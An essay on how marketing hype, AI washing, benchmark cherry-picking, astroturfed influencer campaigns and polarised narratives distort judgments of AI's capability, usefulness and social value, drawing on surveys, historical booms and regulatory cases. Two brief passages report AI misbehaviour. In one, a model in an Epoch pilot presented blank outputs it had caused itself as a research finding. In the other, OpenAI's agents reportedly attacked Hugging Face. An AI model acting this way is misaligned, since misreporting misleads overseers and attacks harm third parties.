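# How marketing hype, fake accounts and polarised debate distort judgments of what AI is worth

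## What does it mean to misjudge the value of AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work people associate with human thinking, such as writing letters, recognising faces or planning a route. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, the name has mostly meant generative AI, which is software that learns patterns from huge amounts of text, images or code and produces new material on request. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from about a third in 2024. *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, by the economist Jason Furman (2026), puts American spending on data centres and the computers inside them at roughly $840 billion a year.

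To misjudge AI's value is to believe it is worth more or less than the evidence supports. But "worth" has at least four meanings here, and people switch between them mid-argument, often without noticing.

### Four meanings of value

Capability is what an AI system can do when tested on a task. The best systems are now extraordinarily capable. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cites the recent "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, as an example of how AI already seems to be speeding up research. Usefulness is what a person or organisation gains from using AI on real work, minus the time and money spent using and checking it.

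Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave leading models some of its staff's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and staff marked the results as they would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. That score makes the work look better than it was, because any of those pieces would have been rejected or sent back if a human had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented the blanks as a finding about the models it was testing.

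Hong and colleagues give several reasons why ordinary test scores overstate how well AI does real work. Test makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and often compare new models with old models rather than with people, and developers sometimes train models to do well on the test. Newer models have not closed the gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither of the top two models on Epoch's own capability index met the standard for an employee.

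Even so, AI systems are improving. Epoch dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. The Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, counts how often human judges rate an AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 2.5% for the best system when the test came out and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Both tests measure whether AI can do the whole job alone, which is a stricter standard than whether it helps. A flawed draft can still save time if finding the flaws takes less time than the draft saved.

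A third thing to judge is AI's effect on the whole economy. Furman ran the Federal Reserve's economic model with and without the data-centre boom, and found that the boom had raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. The figure is small mainly because American firms import most of the equipment. His simulation counts the spending but leaves out any gain in productivity, so the result would be the same if the data centres stood idle. He calls the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find small effects so far, and they think the recent rise in US productivity mostly began before generative AI arrived, though they expect large and lasting effects eventually. These small averages could still hide big gains for particular people, since most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

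The last question is whether AI is good for society, including its effects on jobs, schooling, friendship, the environment and the power of the companies that build it. Evidence can settle only part of this question. Someone who thinks chatbots make people lonelier may have the facts wrong, but no productivity study can show that it is a mistake to give up some economic growth to protect friendship, because that is a choice about what matters.

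Suppose a bookkeeper has a chatbot draft her reminders to clients who owe money. It saves her an hour or two a week, and she would miss it. She also thinks chatbots are wrecking her son's schooling and would vote to keep them out of his classroom. Her brother, a roofer, admires what he reads about AI and mathematics and tells everyone about it. But when he had a chatbot write his quotes, he spent longer correcting the measurements than the writing used to take, so he stopped. Neither of them is confused, because how useful AI is to them and what they think of it more broadly are separate judgments.

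Many people are in the bookkeeper's position. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University poll in which 65% of US adults had used a chatbot in the past week and 69% thought AI would weaken bonds between people. At least a third of adults must therefore belong to both groups. Using a chatbot doesn't prove that someone gains from it, but users reported far more gains than losses, with 52% saying AI had improved their motivation to learn new skills and 5% saying it had worsened it. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, likewise found that the same people are often both excited and nervous about AI. Other people are closer to the brother's position. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports on a 37-country survey in which some people felt positive about AI but did not trust its answers.

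Opinions about AI's ability and its social good can also change separately over time. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that since 2023, the share of Americans who think AI is worse than people at driving has fallen by seven points, and the share who think it is worse at giving medical advice has fallen by five. The share who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023 and 39% in 2026, with a dip in between. So when somebody calls AI overrated, it makes sense to ask whether they mean its ability, its effect on society or something else.

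### Words for exaggeration and fakery

Hype means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and that people spread to win attention, money or support. A chief executive who shows investors one good demonstration and promises the end of office work within a year is hyping the technology. The philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022) uses a medical case to distinguish hype from fraud in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*. In 2016 the *Washington Post* reported that Stanford researchers were "stunned" by a stem-cell experiment that had helped a stroke patient walk. The trial had 18 patients, six of whom suffered serious adverse effects, and its design could test only safety. Intemann counts the coverage as hype, whether or not anyone meant to deceive, because it encouraged readers to believe more than the trial could show. She regards Theranos, the blood-testing company that fabricated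 claims about what its technology could do, as a clear case of fraud.

A sincere forecast that turns out wrong is different again. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet had mattered no more to the economy than the fax machine, a line that *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) quotes against him. Krugman was badly wrong, but a forecaster lies only if he does not believe his own forecast. His mistake is also a reminder that people underestimate new technologies as well as overestimate them.

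AI washing is a false or exaggerated claim that a product uses AI, or about what its AI does. For example, a company might sell a scheduling app as "AI-powered" although it runs on a short list of fixed rules. Much hype is about the future and can't be checked yet, but AI washing is about products already on sale, which is why American regulators have been able to fine companies for it. The word "AI" is vague, which makes such claims harder to disprove. Coyne (2026) points out in *Cutting Through the AI Hype* that technology companies often use the word to create excitement rather than to describe what they have built.

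Astroturfing is organised, paid-for opinion that its sponsors present as spontaneous public opinion. A company is astroturfing if it pays fifty people to post that they have "just discovered" its writing tool. Buying a labelled advertisement for the tool is not astroturfing, because readers can see who paid for it.

A sock puppet is an account that someone runs under a false identity while hiding an interest, such as the founder of the writing tool posing as a delighted customer. One person can do this without a budget. An astroturfing campaign may instead consist entirely of real people posting under their own names without disclosing that they are paid. A bot is an account run wholly or partly by software. An account that automatically replies to every complaint about the writing tool with praise is a bot, but so is one that posts earthquake alerts, which deceives nobody. An account can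 be both a bot and a sock puppet if software runs it under a false identity that hides someone's interest.

Opinion is polarised when it gathers at two opposed ends, with few people in the middle. A staff meeting is polarised if half the room wants to ban chatbots and the other half wants to make them compulsory. Roser's (2026) *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* compares five surveys, all of which lean negative, so American opinion looks more lopsided than polarised. Affective polarisation is dislike of the people on the other side, as distinct from disagreement with their views. Two colleagues may agree on how often a chatbot gets things wrong and still despise each other for being too keen on AI or too hostile to it.

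### Four stories about AI

Much public argument about AI relies on ready-made stories that combine claims about capability, social good and predictions. *VET*, by the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026), offers a way to separate them. The name stands for three dimensions along which views of AI can vary.

Valence runs from very negative to very positive. It covers the effects people expect from AI, their attitudes to related subjects such as capitalism, privacy or the technology industry, and the good or bad motives that some people ascribe to AI. Effectiveness runs from weak to powerful and covers both accuracy and reliability. Morris thinks it is most meaningful when compared with a baseline, usually how well people do the same task. Trajectory runs from slow to fast and combines three speeds: how fast the technology improves, how fast people adopt it and how fast it affects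 the world. These speeds can differ; for example, AI may find candidate drugs very quickly while patient trials and regulatory approval take as long as ever.

Morris then identifies four stories that dominate American media.

| Story | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | What it exaggerates, according to Morris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast | How closely today's systems match human ability, the speed of adoption, and how much technology alone can solve |
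| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast | How likely and how near catastrophe is, and how capable AI is |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow | How poorly AI works, and how slowly it will improve |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | How gradual the change will be, and so how long people have to prepare |

Hype in this scheme is a whole outlook rather than a single inflated claim. Morris finds it in essays by the heads of AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, that predict abundance within years. Her best counter-example is the self-driving car. Robotaxis have a better safety record than human drivers, yet public suspicion, regulation and infrastructure have kept them to a few cities. She adds that today's models can be brilliant at one task and poor at a similar one, so people who see AI do one task well and assume it has all-round human skill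 will use it where it fails.

Doom is the view that AI may kill or disempower humanity. Its firmest proponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, puts the chance close to 100%. Morris's case is weakest here. She calls such outcomes extremely unlikely but gives no estimate of her own, and the figures she reports from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, between 10% and 50%, are not small. She makes a more interesting point about usefulness, that warnings of overwhelmingly powerful AI may lead people to trust it too much.

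Morris associates denial with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con* and with the psychologist Gary Marcus. She has plenty of evidence against it, though not all of it shows that AI is useful. ChatGPT's hundred million users within two months show demand, and high scores on coding tests show capability. Software that takes notes so that doctors can spend more time with patients is much closer to evidence of usefulness. She also seems right to object that deniers demand perfection when the fair comparison is with fallible humans. She is less persuasive when she sees a conflict between saying that AI does not work and fearing that firms will adopt it too fast. A firm that replaces good staff with a bad system does harm because the system is bad.

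Normalcy is the mildest of the four. Its best-known statement is an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AI with electricity and the personal computer, inventions that took decades to raise productivity. Morris replies by citing new mathematical results, AI's growing part in building better AI, and a model called Mythos that Anthropic withheld because it had found so many critical security flaws. This is evidence against slow technical progress, but much weaker evidence against slow economic impact. The small economic effects that Furman and the Federal Reserve economists measured are about what a believer in normalcy would expect at this stage.

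Placing a view in the grid can show which part of it needs checking and what sort of evidence to check it against. It does not show that the view is false, because an extreme view can be true and a moderate one badly mistaken. In 1998, the claim that the internet would transform commerce would have been closer to the hype corner than Krugman's comparison of the internet to the fax machine, but it was also closer to the truth.

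### From claim to judgment

Morris notes that most adults have no access to formal teaching about AI, so the news and social media do much to shape what they know. Four steps lead from a laboratory to a person's opinion of AI: somebody makes a claim, some claims get amplified, people read them, and people form judgments.

Exaggeration can begin in the research paper itself. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The researchers who introduced the technique left open whether the model was really reasoning, but used the phrase "elicits reasoning" in their title. LaCroix and colleagues trace such phrases from papers to press releases, headlines and investors' presentations, and then back into the companies' own messaging.

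Amplification decides which claims reach a large audience. Editors and the software that orders social media feeds amplify claims, and paid or fake accounts may add to this. Morris suspects that normalcy gets less coverage than its rivals because both news and social media favour the extreme and the negative. Readers then compare what they have seen with what they have tried themselves, as the roofer did with his quotes. A false claim can fail to affect people's judgment at any of these steps. It changes no minds if nobody repeats it, and even if millions of people see it, their opinion of the chatbot on their own phone may stay the same.

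## How do companies and the press oversell AI?

### Two earlier booms

In the summer of 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced his machine, the perceptron, in the house magazine of his laboratory in Buffalo, New York. Rosenblatt (1958) told readers they were "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". The perceptron was an early neural network, a web of simple units, loosely like brain cells, whose signals grow stronger with use.

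No such machine existed yet. Rosenblatt had worked out the mathematics and simulated the design on an IBM computer. He calculated that a small perceptron trained on 100 squares and 100 circles would correctly identify 92% of the shapes it had already seen and 85% of new ones. But an experimenter had to supply the right answers during training. Later in the article, Rosenblatt admitted that if nobody intervened, this version would end up giving the same answer to everything.

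The Navy, which paid for the research, made an even bolder claim. In July its research office declared in the Digital Computer Newsletter (1958) that Rosenblatt had "successfully demonstrated and proven" the idea of a machine that perceives without training, though the pilot model was about a year from completion. The *New York Times* ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", and a Tulsa newspaper ran "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and blamed them for some of other scientists' hostility towards his work. His complaint was fair about the Tulsa headline, but the boldest idea in the coverage, a machine that learns by itself, came from him and his sponsor.

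The finished perceptron filled a room and had 400 light sensors. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes mid-1960s film in which a researcher trains it to tell men from women, and it mistakes the Beatle George Harrison for a woman because of his hair. Kilian Weinberger, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the magazine that the machine mimicked a single neuron. Yet today's AI consists mostly of neural networks, so the 1958 publicity was roughly right about the method, though badly wrong about the machine. The method needed decades of improvement in chips and far more data.

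The AI boom of the 1980s had a real product behind it, the expert system. These programs applied rules that engineers had collected by interviewing human experts. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes the showpiece, XCON, which turned customers' orders to the computer maker DEC into manufacturing plans. Its first version had 480 rules, and DEC estimated that XCON and a sister program saved it over $40 million a year. Almost every textbook and magazine article on expert systems repeated the story.

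Governments joined in because they were afraid of Japan, which had announced an ambitious computing programme. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who co-founded three companies during the boom, told Americans that only massive public investment in expert systems would stop Japan overtaking them. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a large AI programme and promised Congress direct military uses, with self-driving vehicles as the test case. One veteran of the boom remembered about one new expert-systems company appearing each week.

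In 1984 Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, told a conference of AI researchers that inflated expectations would "eventually result in disaster". He sketched a worst case in which government projects failed, companies folded and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. He thought it unlikely, but by the end of the decade it was happening much as he had described. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. By 2010 English-language books and other texts mentioned AI less than a third as often as they had at the peak. Haigh argues that the earlier winter popular histories place in the 1970s never happened, and that the field grew steadily through that decade.

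Expert systems failed as a business largely because they needed experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its own. DEC could presumably afford them, given the savings it reported. Most of its imitators couldn't, and they struggled to hire people with the right skills at all. DEC's XCON story was true, but it misled buyers because the success was untypical and the version most people read left out the maintenance.

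### Why promises pay

Feigenbaum's warnings about Japan helped raise money for the technology he was promoting. The central idea of *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is that promises of this sort attract investment, talented people and respectability, which make the promises more likely to come true.

Suppose a founder announces that her software will do a bookkeeper's whole job within three years. Investors who believe her put in money, and she uses it to hire engineers who would otherwise have worked on something else. A few accountancy firms, worried about falling behind, try an early version and report its mistakes. Three years later the software does half the job. Her forecast was wrong, but the software is better than it would have been if she had kept quiet. The result alone doesn't show whether she was honest, because that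 depends on what she believed when she made the forecast.

Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when its usefulness is unproven and it still needs funding. Outsiders also have the least evidence to check then. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars who have studied such promises since 2002, observes that early hype often proves vastly out of proportion to the results.

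Promises about AI can help fulfil themselves by attracting money and talent, but this did not always work in the 1980s. DARPA's funding helped improve speech recognition and paid for work at Carnegie Mellon University that later self-driving cars built on. It could not make expert systems cheap to maintain.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) stresses that charismatic leaders have far more power than others to make promises that people believe, and that hype always benefits some people at the expense of others. Researchers can be among those who lose. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator compares the expert-systems boom with today's AI boom and warns that a bust reduces research funding as well as commercial investment.

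Some researchers think the present boom is already doing harm. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, from a panel chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, includes a survey in which 79% of respondents disagreed that current perceptions of AI's abilities match reality, and 74% said that hype is driving the direction of research. Only about a third of participants chose to answer these questions, and the people most annoyed by hype were probably the most likely to do so.

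Headlines from 1958 suggest that AI hype had already reached the general press, although Brooks's panel says it stayed mostly in conferences and scientific magazines until recently. The difference now is that hundreds of millions of people can try the product for themselves, whereas few readers of the *New York Times* ever used a perceptron.

### Today's techniques

Demonstrations are an old way of overselling AI. Around 1971 Terry Winograd, then at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that answered typed questions about toy blocks on a simulated table and moved them on request. Textbooks reprinted a conversation with it for decades. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the conversation and that the program was never reliable, even in its tiny world.

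Video editing makes it easier to oversell AI. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to chat aloud with someone who was drawing a duck. Google then acknowledged that it had given the model still images and typed prompts, and had added the voice afterwards. Gemini had produced the answers, but not in a live conversation. Even an unedited demonstration shows only that the system succeeded once. A buyer also needs to know how often it fails and how long people take to notice the failures.

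Companies can oversell a model even with benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, because they choose which tests to report, which rivals to put on the chart and sometimes which version of their own model to enter. In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had earned that place with an experimental version tuned for conversation, as it disclosed in small print. LMArena later ranked the released version 32nd.

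Researchers led by Shivalika Singh reported later that month that Meta had privately tried 27 variants on the site before the launch. Publishing only the best of many scores tends to exaggerate a model's quality even if every score is honest, because each contains some luck. If, for example, all 27 variants were equally good and luck typically moved a score by about ten points either way, the best of them would look about 20 points better than it was.

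Hints from insiders are harder to check than scores because they contain almost no specific claims. Readers can imagine the product they want, and the author has nothing specific to retract. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a six-word story on X, "near the singularity; unclear which side". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines begin to improve themselves faster than people can follow. Rumours of a secret breakthrough spread, and about two weeks later Altman complained that the hype was "out of control" and told his followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold.

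A specific claim is riskier for the person who makes it. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in papers other people had already published. Weil deleted his post. Finding forgotten papers is useful, and AI has since contributed to much bigger mathematical results, but Weil had credited GPT-5 with new solutions.

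Long-range forecasts can't be proved wrong so quickly. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays that the heads of rival companies published in autumn 2024. Neither essay announced a product. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about a thousand words long. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, is ten times that length and imagines the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.

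Barkett finds the same four moves in both. Each author denies being a prophet but makes prophecies anyway. Each presents very powerful AI as the natural next stage of history, and so hardly mentions a slower or different path. Each concedes real risks but fits them into a hopeful story. And each makes firms like his own seem indispensable to a good outcome without dwelling on those firms' commercial interests.

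Barkett takes the resemblance between two rivals' essays as a sign that their position in the industry produces this kind of writing, regardless of the author's personality. Two essays are weak evidence for so general a claim. He accepts that executives' wish to reassure investors and regulators partly explains the essays, but it may explain them entirely. He also grants that close reading can't show whether the essays persuaded anyone.

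The four moves also do not show that the forecasts are false, since a correct forecast could use all of them. But someone deciding whether to buy a chatbot cannot learn from an essay about curing disease whether this year's model can handle invoices. Readers may still let a grand forecast influence their view of the product.

Ordinary words can have a similar effect. LaCroix and colleagues call it "glosslighting" when someone gives a familiar, human-sounding word a narrow technical meaning. Most listeners hear the familiar meaning, and the speaker can retreat to the technical one when somebody objects. The speaker need not intend to mislead anyone, but LaCroix and colleagues call the practice strategic because its effects are foreseeable and the industry rewards it.

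"Hallucination" is their plainest example. The word normally means a vivid experience of something that isn't there, but in AI it means false output, such as a reference to a book that does not exist. The model has no perceptions and has only produced a likely-looking sequence of words. "Alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and humanity, but engineers usually work on something much narrower, such as training a model on people's recorded preferences between answers. The oldest case is "artificial intelligence" itself, a phrase the computer scientist John McCarthy coined in 1955. LaCroix and colleagues say he chose it to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop.

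Their argument works better for some words than for others. "Reasoning" may well mislead people about what happens inside a model, but it need not exaggerate how good the answers are, because models that write out intermediate steps do solve harder problems. "Hallucination" may have its faults, but it conveys more vividly than "statistical error" that a confident answer may be false.

Journalists then carry some of this material to the public. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 21,773 items about health uses of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The items were news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts from the two years after ChatGPT's release. Their tone was generally positive and became more so. Most described single events instead of wider consequences. When they mentioned risks at all, the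 risk was mostly inaccurate information, and they rarely explained that these models generate new text instead of looking facts up.

News articles and press releases gave more context than amateur posts on TikTok and Reddit, and were more likely to mention risks. The press releases came from bodies such as universities and medical centres, so companies are not the only ones with something to promote.

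The study did not trace stories back to company announcements or check whether the positive ones were accurate, so it supports the claim that coverage is one-sided but not the stronger claim that reporters copy what companies tell them. Its findings also seem at odds with Morris's suspicion that the media favour bad news about AI, perhaps because a tool that helps doctors is easier to like than one that replaces office workers. The data end in December 2024.

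### When the AI isn't there

Some companies go beyond selective truth, as in the cases of AI washing in this table. The SEC (2024), the American financial regulator, brought the cases against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, brought those against DoNotPay and Workado, and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate.

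| Company | What it claimed | What the authorities found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big" | It did not have the AI abilities it claimed between 2019 and 2023 | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and offered expert AI-driven forecasts | The claims were false, and it did not offer a tax service that it advertised | $175,000 penalty |
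| DoNotPay | Its chatbot was a "robot lawyer" | It had never tested whether the chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer | $193,000 payment and a notice to past subscribers |
| Workado | Its detector could spot AI-written text with 98% accuracy | The accuracy on general text was 53% | An order to stop making claims without evidence |
| Nate | Its AI completed online purchases on its own | The automation rate was "effectively zero percent" | Criminal charges in April 2025 |

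Delphia and Global Predictions settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The case against DoNotPay was one of five that the FTC announced in September 2024 as Operation AI Comply. Three of the others were against sellers of get-rich schemes who promised that AI would help buyers run profitable online shops.

Nate is the most revealing case. The details come from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* and remain allegations, so the founder, Albert Saniger, is presumed innocent unless convicted. Nate sold an app that let shoppers skip the checkout. When someone tapped "buy" on a pair of trainers, the app chose the size, entered the address and paid. Saniger told investors that AI did this without human help except in rare difficult cases.

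Prosecutors say hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Saniger, who raised more than $40 million, had bought some AI technology and hired data scientists to improve it, but it never worked consistently. He allegedly told employees to keep the automation rate secret, restricted access to the internal screen that displayed it and called the figures a trade secret. Before the holiday rush in 2021, he had engineers build simple bots to help the contractors.

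A shopper whose trainers arrived might have been perfectly happy with Nate, but would have credited AI with work done by people in the Philippines. The deception mattered more financially to investors, because it hid how much growth would cost. If software completes a purchase, a company can handle a million more at little extra cost, whereas a company that relies on contractors must keep hiring them. Hidden labour therefore makes AI look both more capable and cheaper to run than it is.

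The restaurant-technology company Presto reportedly did something similar. Inquirer POP!'s *Former CEO charged with fraud for faking AI* cites a 2023 Bloomberg report that outsourced workers handled 70% of the drive-through orders that Presto claimed to automate.

The press spreads company claims but also catches some of the false ones, though usually later. In 2022, three years before the indictment, the technology news site The Information reported that Nate used human labour in place of AI (Fortune, 2025).

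These cases can't show how common AI washing is, because nobody knows how many companies have got away with it, but they do show that exaggeration can lower AI's reputation as well as raise it. Matthew Podolsky, then the acting US attorney in Manhattan, argued that deceptions like the one he alleged at Nate take money from honest start-ups and make investors "skeptical of real breakthroughs". Someone who has paid for a "robot lawyer" that can't do legal work may be slow to trust the next legal tool, even if it is good.

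### Are warnings of danger also advertising?

Leaders of AI companies praise their products but also warn that the technology could do terrible harm, and some critics think the warnings help to sell it. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, start from the sociological idea of a moral panic, in which public alarm about a group or activity grows far beyond the harm it does. Usually politicians, newspapers and other outsiders raise the alarm about people on the margins of society. Luccioni and LaCroix point out that the loudest alarms about AI come from chief executives, leading scientists and investors at the companies that build it.

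They call this alarm a sophisticated form of marketing. Claiming that a technology could destroy civilisation implies that it is immensely powerful and, if it is also inevitable, that investors should own some. Meanwhile, the same companies ask for capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build faster than China. Luccioni and LaCroix add that protesters can accidentally help the companies by attacking "AI" as a single force with a will of its own, which is how its makers would like people to see it.

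The argument that AI companies' warnings serve as marketing has some merit. Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model on security grounds was as strong a claim for the model as any advertisement could have made. But the argument combines three claims that need different evidence: that companies issue warnings in order to sell, that the warnings help sales whatever the motive, and that the dangers are smaller than the companies say.

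The best test of the motive behind warnings about AI is to look at people who don't profit from giving them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, quotes him as saying that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and then, "This is not a marketing stunt." The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that month that he also said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

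This is hard to read as a sales pitch. Coxon gave up his job and criticised both of the companies he had worked for. He was also in a good position to know what his colleagues believed. A person who leaves may still hold shares or enjoy the attention, but accusing a company of recklessness is an unlikely way to support its share price. Other warnings are also hard to explain as marketing. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks catastrophe is almost certain, has no AI model to sell and wants companies to stop building them.

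Employees who resign in alarm are likely to be among the most alarmed, so they are a poor guide to how worried the typical engineer is. Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that the fear isn't invented, but much weaker evidence that it is correct, because sincere people can be mistaken.

Obsolete reports that Coxon's message had more than 100 million views on X in a day, and that some people suspected an organised campaign. Obsolete responds that if the AI industry could buy that sort of reach, it would have a much better image. It also reports that Leading the Future, a political fund to which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million, has spent millions against candidates who want to regulate AI. OpenAI says it does not direct the fund. This spending would be odd if frightening the public were simply good for business, because it opposes the politicians who respond to that fear.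 It would make more sense for a company that liked to look powerful but did not want the rules that might follow.

AI companies may be candid about danger to keep their researchers' support as well as to sell chatbots. OpenAI was relatively open after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Obsolete speculates that hiding the attack would have turned OpenAI's own researchers, who are scarce, against the company.

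None of this settles whether warnings raise people's opinion of the product, because a sincere warning may sell it as well as a cynical one. Warnings may also put people off. Rosenblatt got a very frightening headline in 1958, and he believed other scientists respected him less because of it. Only tests on readers could show which effect is more common.

A warning can be true even if the company issuing it has a commercial motive, just as burglary is a real risk even though locksmiths profit from talk of it. Buyers can reasonably ask whether the warning describes a specific ability that someone outside the company can check, such as finding flaws in a particular program. Even then, a model's skill at breaking into computers is very weak evidence of whether it will save a bookkeeper an hour a week.

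## Who uses paid voices and fake accounts in the AI debate, and how many people do they reach?

Readers of an essay by Sam Altman or Dario Amodei know whose interests to take into account. Some other people with money at stake in AI hide their involvement by paying others to speak for them or by inventing fake people. Most of the hidden campaigns that journalists and researchers have exposed were about regulation, chip exports or data centres. The main exception was a wave of fake enthusiasm for DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. But any company selling an AI product could use the same methods, and people who hear a lot about fake accounts may start to doubt honest opinions.

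### How a hidden campaign works

In early 2026, Build American AI was among the clients paying to spread an opinion about AI. It is the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes candidates who want to regulate AI. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, Leading the Future had raised at least $50 million from the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Build American AI does not have to name its donors.

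An agency called SM4 recruited influencers (people who earn money from their social media following) for this campaign, offering deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. Build American AI supplied sample lines. In one, the speaker says, "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US", then worries that China might get hold of her data and her children's. The words "I just learned" make the sponsor's message sound like something a parent found out for herself.

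The influencers then put the message in their own words. Uche Madson, who posts about motherhood, told her 412,000 Instagram followers that investing in American AI was important for innovation and jobs. Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sport, made a video about how AI helps her stay organised, and added that the country should keep building it at home. Linke's video comes closest to a claim about usefulness, but her viewers had no way to know whether the part about staying organised came from her own experience or from the paid assignment. Both women labelled their posts as advertisements but did not name the advertiser, so viewers could not tell that the money came from a political group.

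The journalist Taylor Lorenz was able to report all this in WIRED because SM4 had invited her to take part. Several other creators confirmed receiving similar offers. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) reprints long excerpts from her article. The group campaigns against big technology companies and its own commentary is scathing, but the price, the script and the briefing document come from Lorenz's reporting.

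OpenAI's part in the campaign is in dispute. The company told WIRED that it had given no money or other support to either organisation, and Brockman says he donated in a personal capacity. Obsolete reports that Nathan Leamer, executive director of Build American AI, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a journalist in June. OpenAI denied this. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up Leading the Future but says he takes no part in running it.

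### Following the links

Agencies that pay influencers by results have to track those results, and the tracking can reveal the agency's involvement. Urban Legend, a marketing firm that works with right-wing influencers, pays for each click or other action that a post produces. If an influencer posts a link to an article in favour of selling AI chips to China, a reader who clicks on it first goes through a mycreator.studio link containing a code for the influencer and the campaign. That site records the visit and sends the reader on to the article almost instantly, so Urban Legend can work out what it owes.

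For Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell searched X for posts whose links passed through that address. He found more than 8,000, most of them unrelated to AI. The rest included at least two dozen campaigns about AI, and more than 80 influencers took part in these over more than a year.

Dowdell has good grounds for linking the address to Urban Legend. In 2022, WIRED identified another of the firm's web domains, and links from that domain had passed through mycreator.studio in 2021. Many of the links also lead to pages whose addresses list "urban_legend" as the visitor's source. An archived copy of the firm's software contains its agreement to pay creators for "Conversions", meaning clicks, sign-ups or donations. One influencer who had shared over a hundred of the links also posted an invitation to sign up with Urban Legend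 and become a paid influencer.

All this makes it very likely that Urban Legend ran the campaigns. It is a little less certain that any particular post was paid for, and Dowdell writes that the influencers have "likely" received money. Urban Legend declined to comment.

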